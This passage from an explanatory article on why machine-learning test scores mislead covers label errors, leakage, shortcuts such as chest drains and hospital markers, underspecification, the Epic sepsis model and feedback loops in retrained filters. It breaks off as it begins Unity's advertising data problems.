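In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag labels that a classifier's predictions contradicted. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, choosing between the recorded label, the classifier's label, both and neither. For the two largest collections, they judged only a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were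 wrong. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10% for the doodles in QuickDraw. The average, as mentioned earlier, was at least 3.3%.

When Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image networks, all from 2018 or earlier, on the whole ImageNet test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged. The ranking changed greatly, however, on the 1,428 mislabelled images for which most workers had agreed on another label. The table gives percentages and ranks on those images alone for some of the networks. PyTorch and Keras are the software libraries that supplied the trained networks.

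| Network | Matched the wrong label | Matched the corrected label | Rank, wrong labels | Rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet (Keras) | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| Xception (Keras) | 17.7% | 68.3% | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

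NASNet, a large network, reproduced the wrong label three times as often as ResNet-18, a small one. NASNet ranked first of the 34 networks when scored against the wrong labels and 29th when scored against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The 1,428 mislabeled images make up only about 3% of the images with a settled label, so correcting their labels changes the gap in overall accuracy between these two networks by less than 1 percentage point.

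The same behaviour could change which model looks best in a data set with more errors. The researchers simulated such a data set by removing correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once that share reached 9%.

Northcutt and colleagues suggested that large networks fit every pattern more closely, including patterns in the labelling errors, but the table gives some reason for caution. The same design, ResNet-50, ranks 2nd in its PyTorch version and 28th in its Keras version, which size can't explain. The twelve networks with the best results on the corrected labels all came from PyTorch. AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, a very small network, took the last three places. The selection of images may also have favoured some networks, because a ResNet-50 had flagged the images and proposed the corrected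 labels. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, showed a similar pattern but used only 18 images.

The researchers did not determine the cause. The networks may have learned errors from the training labels, or their developers may have tuned them to the faulty test labels over the years. The experiment shows that one model can score higher than another on the recorded labels but lower on the correct ones. It is weaker evidence that small models are safer in general.

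Audits in 2026 found faulty items in tests for much newer models. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had test cases that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems.

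These audits found errors in the tests but didn't show that models had learned the same errors in training. A test case that rejects correct programs lowers the score of a model that writes them, just as the mislabelled invoices lower the score of filter B. Examining the problems that models fail is a good way to find such faults, but it tends to miss errors that the training and test sets share, because a model that reproduces a wrong label is marked correct.

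### Leakage and duplicates

OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the programming problems in training. This is a form of leakage, in which a model gets information from the test set during training or relies on information it won't have in live use. Leakage can raise a test score even if every label is correct.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews of such errors from 17 scientific fields. Their preprint lists 20 reviews and 329 affected papers. The published version lists 22 reviews, all of which had found leakage, and 294 affected papers. The share of affected papers ranged from all 62 in a radiology review to 11 of 58 in a software engineering review. Because the reviews chose their papers in different ways, the totals can't be used to estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole.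 In the published version, Kapoor and Narayanan treat them as a lower bound.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* lists several of them, including the lack of a separate test set and the selection of features on the training and test data together. The second mistake can produce an impressive result from pure noise. Suppose a study has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that have nothing to do with the illness. A typical measurement will agree with the diagnosis in about 50 patients, but the best of the 10,000 will agree in about 69 by chance. If the researchers pick that measurement before splitting the patients into training and test sets, it will be right for about 69% of the test patients but only about half of new patients.

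Some brain imaging studies may have made a related mistake by using the whole data set to reduce the number of variables before splitting the data into training and test sets.

Duplicates shared by the training and test sets are another type of error. Suppose 30% of the test cases are copies of training cases, and the model has memorised its training set but gets only 80% of new cases right. Its measured accuracy is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%.

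Duplication can also put the same random label error in both the training and test sets. If an annotator mislabels an email and a faulty upload duplicates the record, a random split may put one copy in each set. A model that fits every training label then repeats the annotator's mistake on the test copy, where it counts as correct. Removing duplicates before the split prevents this.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined the effect of leakage in research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models predicted wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each feature a fixed weight. Once the leakage was corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. One likely reason for the earlier difference is that a flexible model can fit leaked information that a rigid one can't. The errors were impossible to spot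 by reading the papers alone, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose a standard form, the model info sheet, for researchers to fill in when they base a scientific claim on a model's performance. They believe it would have made the leakage detectable in every one of these papers.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A model can learn a misleading pattern even if all the records in its data set are correct and no information leaks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

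The rule accurately described the records. Doctors considered asthma a serious danger for people with pneumonia and usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. For patients who went to intensive care, the records contained only their outcomes after that treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know what would happen without it.

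Testing on held-out patients can't expose the problem. The data set in the 2015 paper has 14,199 patients, with 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. The patients with asthma in both groups had received the same special care, so a model that predicts a low risk for them does better on the test than one that predicts the high risk they would face at home.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The team still decided against using a network on patients. The rules had picked up the asthma pattern, so the network almost certainly had too, and it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. No patient was harmed, so the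 case shows a risk rather than an actual failure in use.

Later work supports the team's suspicion that there were more such patterns to find. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana (2017) adds heart disease in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. He presumes that these patients also got to a doctor sooner and received more aggressive care, which is plausible, but he doesn't report testing it.

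The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors probably don't order this test for people who look healthy, so a missing value gives the model information about what the doctor thought of the patient.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model that relies on doctors' judgements can score well in a test and still give doctors little new information. This seems to have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its warning model in 2018. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient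 encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. About 12% of the alerts were correct.

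Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The labels therefore recorded when clinicians recognised sepsis, and patients whose sepsis they missed could be labelled as not having it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so an antibiotic order could raise a patient's risk score and, in the labels, mark the start of the sepsis that the score was supposed to predict. Wong and colleagues instead used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

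Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold without the tuning that hospitals need to do before they use the model. It said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, though it would take about 38 alerts for each such patient.

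Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The 2021 result also can't show how much the labels mattered, because the hospital, definition and timing all differed from those in Epic's own test.

A later evaluation isolates the effect of timing much better. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers analysed the scores the model had given 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals. They changed only how late a prediction could be made and still be counted.

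| Predictions counted | Chance that a patient with sepsis had the higher score |
|---|---|
| Throughout the hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Clinicians order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection. Before they ordered one, the model did little better than a coin toss. Part of the decline may be because any illness is harder to predict earlier. But an early warning is most useful at this stage, and testing the model over the whole hospital stay did not reveal the problem.

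Results at other hospitals were mixed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But in a study of emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, patients whose carers could see the model's warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A model with a modest AUC can evidently still help if its alerts make people act faster.

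Epic released a second version in August 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of the illness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions in four US health systems, which had each tuned the new one on their own past patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test lowered the new version's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so it seems to depend much less than the old one on what clinicians already suspect.

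False alarms remain common. Staff would have to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, according to Epic.

The new test still depends partly on clinicians' decisions. Under the criteria that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore appears in the data as not having it. If the model also gives that patient a low score, the miss counts as a correct prediction.

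### How developers can find shared errors

The most direct check is to have new people label some of the test cases. These should be cases where the model agrees with the recorded label, because shared errors are found only there. Filter A agrees with the recorded label on 9,810 emails, and about 5% of these are mislabelled invoices. A random sample of 60 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Estimating their share to within about 2 percentage points would take a sample of 400.

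The new labels are useful only if they don't depend on the old procedure. The annotators should decide whether the recipient would want the email, without seeing the recorded label or the instruction about invoices. Several annotators can still agree on a wrong label. Chew and colleagues give the example of a false claim that a recent study has proved coffee cures depression. Two annotators who differ in medical knowledge both mark it as unverifiable, so a majority vote would repeat their mistake.

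Confident learning looks for label errors where the model disagrees with the label, and in ImageNet it missed many faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine a random sample of the images it had not flagged, and they found problems with 16% of them. Because unflagged images make up 89% of the collection, this raised the estimated share of faulty labels from 6% to nearly 20%. Most of the newly found problem images fitted both of the classes offered or neither, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged to the other class. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with about 5 for the crowd workers, so this kind of review is feasible for a sample but slow for a whole data set.

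Data from another organisation can also expose a shared error if that organisation labels its data differently. On emails from a company with a similar mix of messages but without the rule about invoices, filter A would score about 93% and filter B about 97%. Data from a second hospital that also identifies sepsis from billing codes would contain the same error. A lower score on outside data doesn't reveal its cause, because the patients may differ as well as the labels. The 2024 sepsis evaluation was informative because it used the same hospital and model and changed only the cut-off time.

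People can find a harmful pattern in a readable model without any new data. The model Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia patients adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can look at a graph of each score and see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so readability did not reduce accuracy in this case. Many image and language models have no comparable list of features to read.

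The problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it. A developer can set the asthma score to zero, or an expert can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training, because other features, such as wheezing, could then carry much of the same information and the pattern would be harder to see. The repaired model may well score lower on the original test set, because the patients with asthma in that set did survive more often.

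Whether the pattern needs repair depends on what the model is for. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to forecast deaths under the care patients now receive. Its forecasts will be more accurate if the asthma score is left as it is, but a hospital that used the same model to decide whom to send home would endanger patients with asthma.

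## When the test set lacks the cases on which the model fails

A test with correct labels can still miss a failure if it contains too few of the cases on which the model fails. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test set of 10,000 cases. A subgroup that makes up 0.1% of all cases supplies about ten of them, and getting all ten wrong costs the model 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The standard error of the score is more than twice as large, at 0.22 points:

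$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

Choosing a different random test set would often change the score by more than the failure does. In a million live cases, however, the model would make about 1,000 wrong predictions on the subgroup.

### What a clean result rules out

A developer who suspects the subgroup can score its ten cases separately, but ten successes prove little. If the model fails on a share p of the subgroup, it gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean result still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

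$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no errors on n test cases, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For ten cases from a subgroup, the approximation gives 30% and the exact formula 26%, so a model that fails on a quarter of the subgroup could pass. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases from the subgroup without a failure. If the subgroup makes up one in a thousand cases, a random sample would need about 300,000 cases to include that many. Collecting cases from the subgroup on purpose takes far fewer cases, but the developer has to know what the subgroup is.

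The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same population as future cases. Ten X-rays of one patient are closer to one independent case than to ten, and 300 X-rays from one hospital are weak evidence of how the model will perform at another.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then recorded which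 pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

The network had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure was well above the figure for cases without a drain because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had one. The network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while patients with a drain are already under treatment and usually in little danger.

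This failure can happen even when every label is correct. If drains were similarly common in the training images, a network could learn to identify most pneumothoraces by detecting the drain, and the few untreated cases would do little to correct it. This explanation fits the figures, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't test it by retraining the network on images without drains.

A model can do poorly on rare and subtle cases without any such giveaway. Another network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The second figure is imprecise because it reflects only about four missed fractures.

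Label errors can also be concentrated in one subgroup. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were originally labelled abnormal. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.91 overall. The disease is hard to see on an X-ray, so the label errors may be only part of the reason for the lower AUC.

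An overall error rate can hide label errors concentrated in a small subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the training set and 60% of its labels are wrong, those errors add only 0.6 percentage points to the label error rate of the whole set, but the model learns about the subgroup mostly from wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) calls label noise concentrated in minority subgroups a "previously overlooked challenge" and tests methods on data in which up to 60% of the labels in those subgroups are wrong and none are wrong elsewhere.

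### Hospitals as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. The chest drain is one, and the hospital that took the X-ray can be another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from both institutions and on patients from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

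The network trained on both sites had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two sites together, but only 0.815 in Indiana, 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The joint score was higher than the score within either site because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about nine in ten of the joint test set's pneumonia cases but only two in ten of those without pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

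Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two sites, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right. Another network correctly sorted all 449 emergency department images and all 5,805 ward images from Mount Sinai, where the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. A model built for a single hospital can therefore learn shortcuts too.

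To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but divided the cases differently between the two sites.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new patients from both sites | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
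| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the familiar sites. Its results in Indiana were similar to those on the familiar sites only with the balanced set. The gap between the two columns is convincing, but the decline within the Indiana column is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

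The training data caused this failure by linking the diagnosis to the site, and inconsistent labelling probably strengthened the link. At Mount Sinai, a program marked an image as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sites used. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker, and Zech and colleagues couldn't determine how much each factor contributed.

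### Equal scores, different models

The training data may also be insufficient to determine which of several models is right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on a held-out test but behave differently elsewhere.

The paper illustrates the idea with an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β per day and remain infectious for D days on average. In the early weeks, the number of infections grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early data show this rate but not β or D separately. A growth rate of 0.1 could come from β = 0.3 and D = 5, or from β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both models fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 6% of the population will be infected at the peak and the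 second predicts 30%. Testing them on held-out data from the same weeks can't show which is right.

Large networks have millions of parameters that the data may leave undetermined in this way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million other pictures. They tested all the copies on distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

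| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ImageNet. On pixelated pictures, their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which suggests that the best and worst copies were about 11 points apart. A copy's ImageNet score did not reliably predict its score on the distorted pictures. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet, where all the copies did similarly badly.

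Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease were trained on pictures from four types of camera and differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. Their AUCs varied more on pictures from a fifth type than on pictures from the original four. The test on the fifth type used only 287 pictures, but the small sample would not explain all of the extra variation. The training data had no pictures from the fifth type, so nothing in it determined how the networks should treat them.

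Underspecification needs a different remedy from a shortcut such as relying on the hospital. A model that avoids that shortcut scores lower on the joint test, where the hospital does predict the label. In an underspecified problem, some of the equally accurate models may already behave well elsewhere, so a developer can use an additional test to pick one without losing accuracy on the original test.

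### What further tests can find

Subgroup reporting, which gives a separate score for each group, would have exposed the drain problem if the data had recorded drains. Developers can ask experts to list the important subgroups in advance and then label the test cases, but this misses any subgroup the experts leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have about each patient. Training methods that protect the worst-off group have the same limit, since most need the groups to be specified.

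Reviewing the model's mistakes can reveal a subgroup that nobody has named, as it did with the drains. That worked because untreated cases were common among the missed pneumothoraces. But the rare subgroup from the start of this section accounts for only ten of about 500 mistakes, and a reviewer would have to notice what those ten have in common.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a program to group the test images by the network's internal features, then compared groups with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, a difference a radiologist would easily spot. For the limb X-rays, the two groups had similar shares of joint disease (12% and 8%). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason grouping can fail. Training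 encourages a network to discard details that seem irrelevant to the label, so its features may no longer capture what distinguishes the images it gets wrong.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for unnamed subgroups in the training data instead. Once a network has fitted all its labels, the loss no longer separates examples that follow a shortcut from those that contradict it. But the network has fitted the contradictory examples individually, and a small fixed change to the input flips its predictions for them far more often. Kumar tested the method on Waterbirds, where most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Giving the detected examples more weight raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The method can't help with a subgroup that is missing from the training data,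 and predictions for mislabeled examples may well flip as easily as those for rare ones.

Testing a model at outside sites can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, provided the shortcut doesn't work there. The Indiana test exposed the hospital shortcut in this way. Testing at a second hospital might not expose the drain shortcut, because doctors use drains everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on common medical practice may do well at new sites and still be of little use.

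Whether a test on outside data reveals a failure also depends on which data the developer chooses. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a fake-news detector with a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, of 99.1%. Average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks articles, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964 on articles from a different period, but to 0.9475 on new topics. A developer who had tested only on the different period would have found almost nothing wrong. A model can also fail on new data from the same source. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues report that the AUC of a network for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution.

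Stress tests deliberately change a model's inputs. Some blur pictures, for example, and others swap a detail that shouldn't affect the prediction and check whether it does. These tests can reveal differences between models with equal test scores, but each covers only a change that somebody thought to try. In the ResNet-50 experiment, a copy's result on one distortion poorly predicted its result on another.

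Disagreement between copies of a model can also be a warning sign here. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. But disagreement can't reveal a shortcut that all the copies have learned, just as it can't reveal label errors they share.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

Given these failures, a model with a better test score might not do better once conditions change. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case that it will in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a newly collected version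 of the ImageNet test set and 98.4% for satellite pictures from later years. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but the models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data.

Models that were 95% accurate on tissue samples from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The samples differed between hospitals largely because of how each hospital stained and photographed them.

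The line is consistent with the ResNet-50 experiment because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ImageNet scores differed by only about a tenth of a point. Differences that small could predict almost nothing. A test score that is useful for rejecting poor models can still be a bad way to choose among the best.

Later work found more serious exceptions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show that the models with the best familiar accuracy can do worse on shifted data, so researchers who select models by familiar accuracy can miss the ones that do best on shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the line often results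 from averaging over very different cases. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen's team trained thousands of models and searched the shifted data for examples that the models with the best familiar accuracy got wrong. Such a search will tend to find some failures, but the team set aside examples that were simply hard to classify, and the rest formed coherent groups. Average accuracy over all shifted cases can therefore follow the line while accuracy on a subgroup falls as familiar accuracy rises.

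The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, tested 44 chest X-ray models trained or evaluated on the NIH images. The models' scores there had correlations of 0.79 to 0.83 with their scores on three outside collections, but only 0.45 on a fourth, which covers a single disease. Their proposed measure uses no outside data:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between predictions for the same patient}}{\text{average squared difference between predictions for different patients}}$$

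A high value means that the predictions depend more on the patient than on how a particular X-ray was taken. On the first three collections, this value predicted outside performance about as well as the NIH score did. It also partly predicted which models would do better or worse than expected from their NIH scores, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51.

Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data are less closely related for groups than for averages. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found no strong correlation between a model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data and its worst-group accuracy after the mix of data sources changed, though it compared only five training runs.

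*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training of text classifiers with invariant risk minimisation, which favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. In all nine experiments with built-in shortcuts, ordinary training was more accurate on test data that resembled the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers inverted the shortcuts, invariant risk minimisation was more accurate in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Real shifts rarely invert a shortcut, so these gaps show the harm of choosing the wrong method in an extreme case.

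### Wrong training labels can reverse the relation

Fitting wrong labels can make the line relating test accuracy to accuracy after deployment slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a linear classifier that has a few useful features and many irrelevant ones. The useful features can't account for a wrong label, so a model that fits every label has to put weight on the irrelevant ones.

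This weight may do no visible harm on familiar data. Suppose the useful features add 1 to the score for the correct class, and 100 irrelevant features are each +1 or −1 at random, with a weight of 0.02. Their contributions mostly cancel, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the prediction is almost never wrong. If live conditions shift every irrelevant feature by 0.6 in the direction that lowers the score, the contributions no longer cancel. The average score falls by 100 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2, from 1 to −0.2, and about 84% of the predictions are wrong. A model with weights of 0.01 would also be almost never wrong on the original test, but after the same shift its average score would still be 0.4 and almost every prediction would be right.

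More training data can make a model less accurate after deployment, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels to fit. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding examples raised accuracy on data like the training set but lowered it on shifted data. With clean labels, accuracy improved on both. The harm also depends on the direction of the shift, and it fades when the shift doesn't move the irrelevant features against the weights the model gives them.

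The researchers then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images from the same source as those in Miller and colleagues' study. They built in a shortcut by linking the type of object to the region of the world, and in some runs they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. With clean labels, the two accuracies tended to rise together despite the shortcut.

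A noise rate of 50% is far above the few per cent that audits of well-known data sets usually find. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, the relation stayed positive at low noise rates, so a small share of wrong labels probably won't reverse it. Some of the satellite networks hadn't fitted all the noisy labels because they were smaller, had stronger penalties on their weights or had stopped training early. Among those networks, the relation was weaker but still positive.

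## Failures that appear only in live use

Before release, developers test a model on labelled cases from the past. In live use, it receives kinds of cases missing from that data, and the correct answers arrive late or never. A hospital model that predicts death within 14 days and scores 1,000 patients a day will have made 14,000 predictions before the first day's outcomes are all known. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

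Many developers also retrain a deployed model on fresh data. They often check this data less carefully than the original training set, so new errors can enter after the model has passed its tests. The model's own predictions can also influence the labels in the fresh data.

### How a model can produce its own wrong labels

A spam filter might retrain every month on its own log, which labels each message with the filter's decision unless the recipient corrects it. Every month, 1,000 genuine invoices arrive from a new accounting program, and the filter can't tell them apart.

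1. A bad batch of labels in the original training set marked 60% of these invoices as spam. The filter therefore gives each of them a 60% probability of being spam and sends all 1,000 to the spam folder.
2. Recipients find 100 of them and click "not spam". The log now contains 100 invoices labelled genuine and 900 labelled spam.
3. After retraining on the log, the filter gives these invoices a 90% probability of being spam. The test set comes from the same log, so the filter's measured accuracy on the invoices is 90%, while its true accuracy is zero.
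4. The provider automatically deletes messages with a spam probability above 85%. Nobody can rescue the invoices any more, so the log labels all 1,000 as spam, and the next version of the filter is almost certain about them.

The share of wrong labels has risen from 60% to 90% and then to 100%, although no annotator has made another mistake, because the loop strengthens whichever answer the filter starts with. If the original share had been 40%, the filter would have delivered the invoices, recipients would have left them in the inbox, and the log would have corrected the error.

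The provider can break the loop by delivering a random 2% of the messages that the filter would otherwise hide. Recipients would then see about 20 of the invoices each month and treat them as genuine. If retraining uses only these delivered messages to represent the flagged mail and counts each one 50 times, the 20 invoices count as much as all 1,000 would. The drawback is that recipients also see 2% of the real spam.

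### Bad data in Unity's advertising models

Unity makes software for building video games and also sells advertising inside games. In its earnings call for the first quarter of 2022, Unity reported that two problems had hurt its advertising business. A fault in its platform had made Audience Pinpointer, its ad-targeting tool, less accurate. Part of its training data had also lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer.

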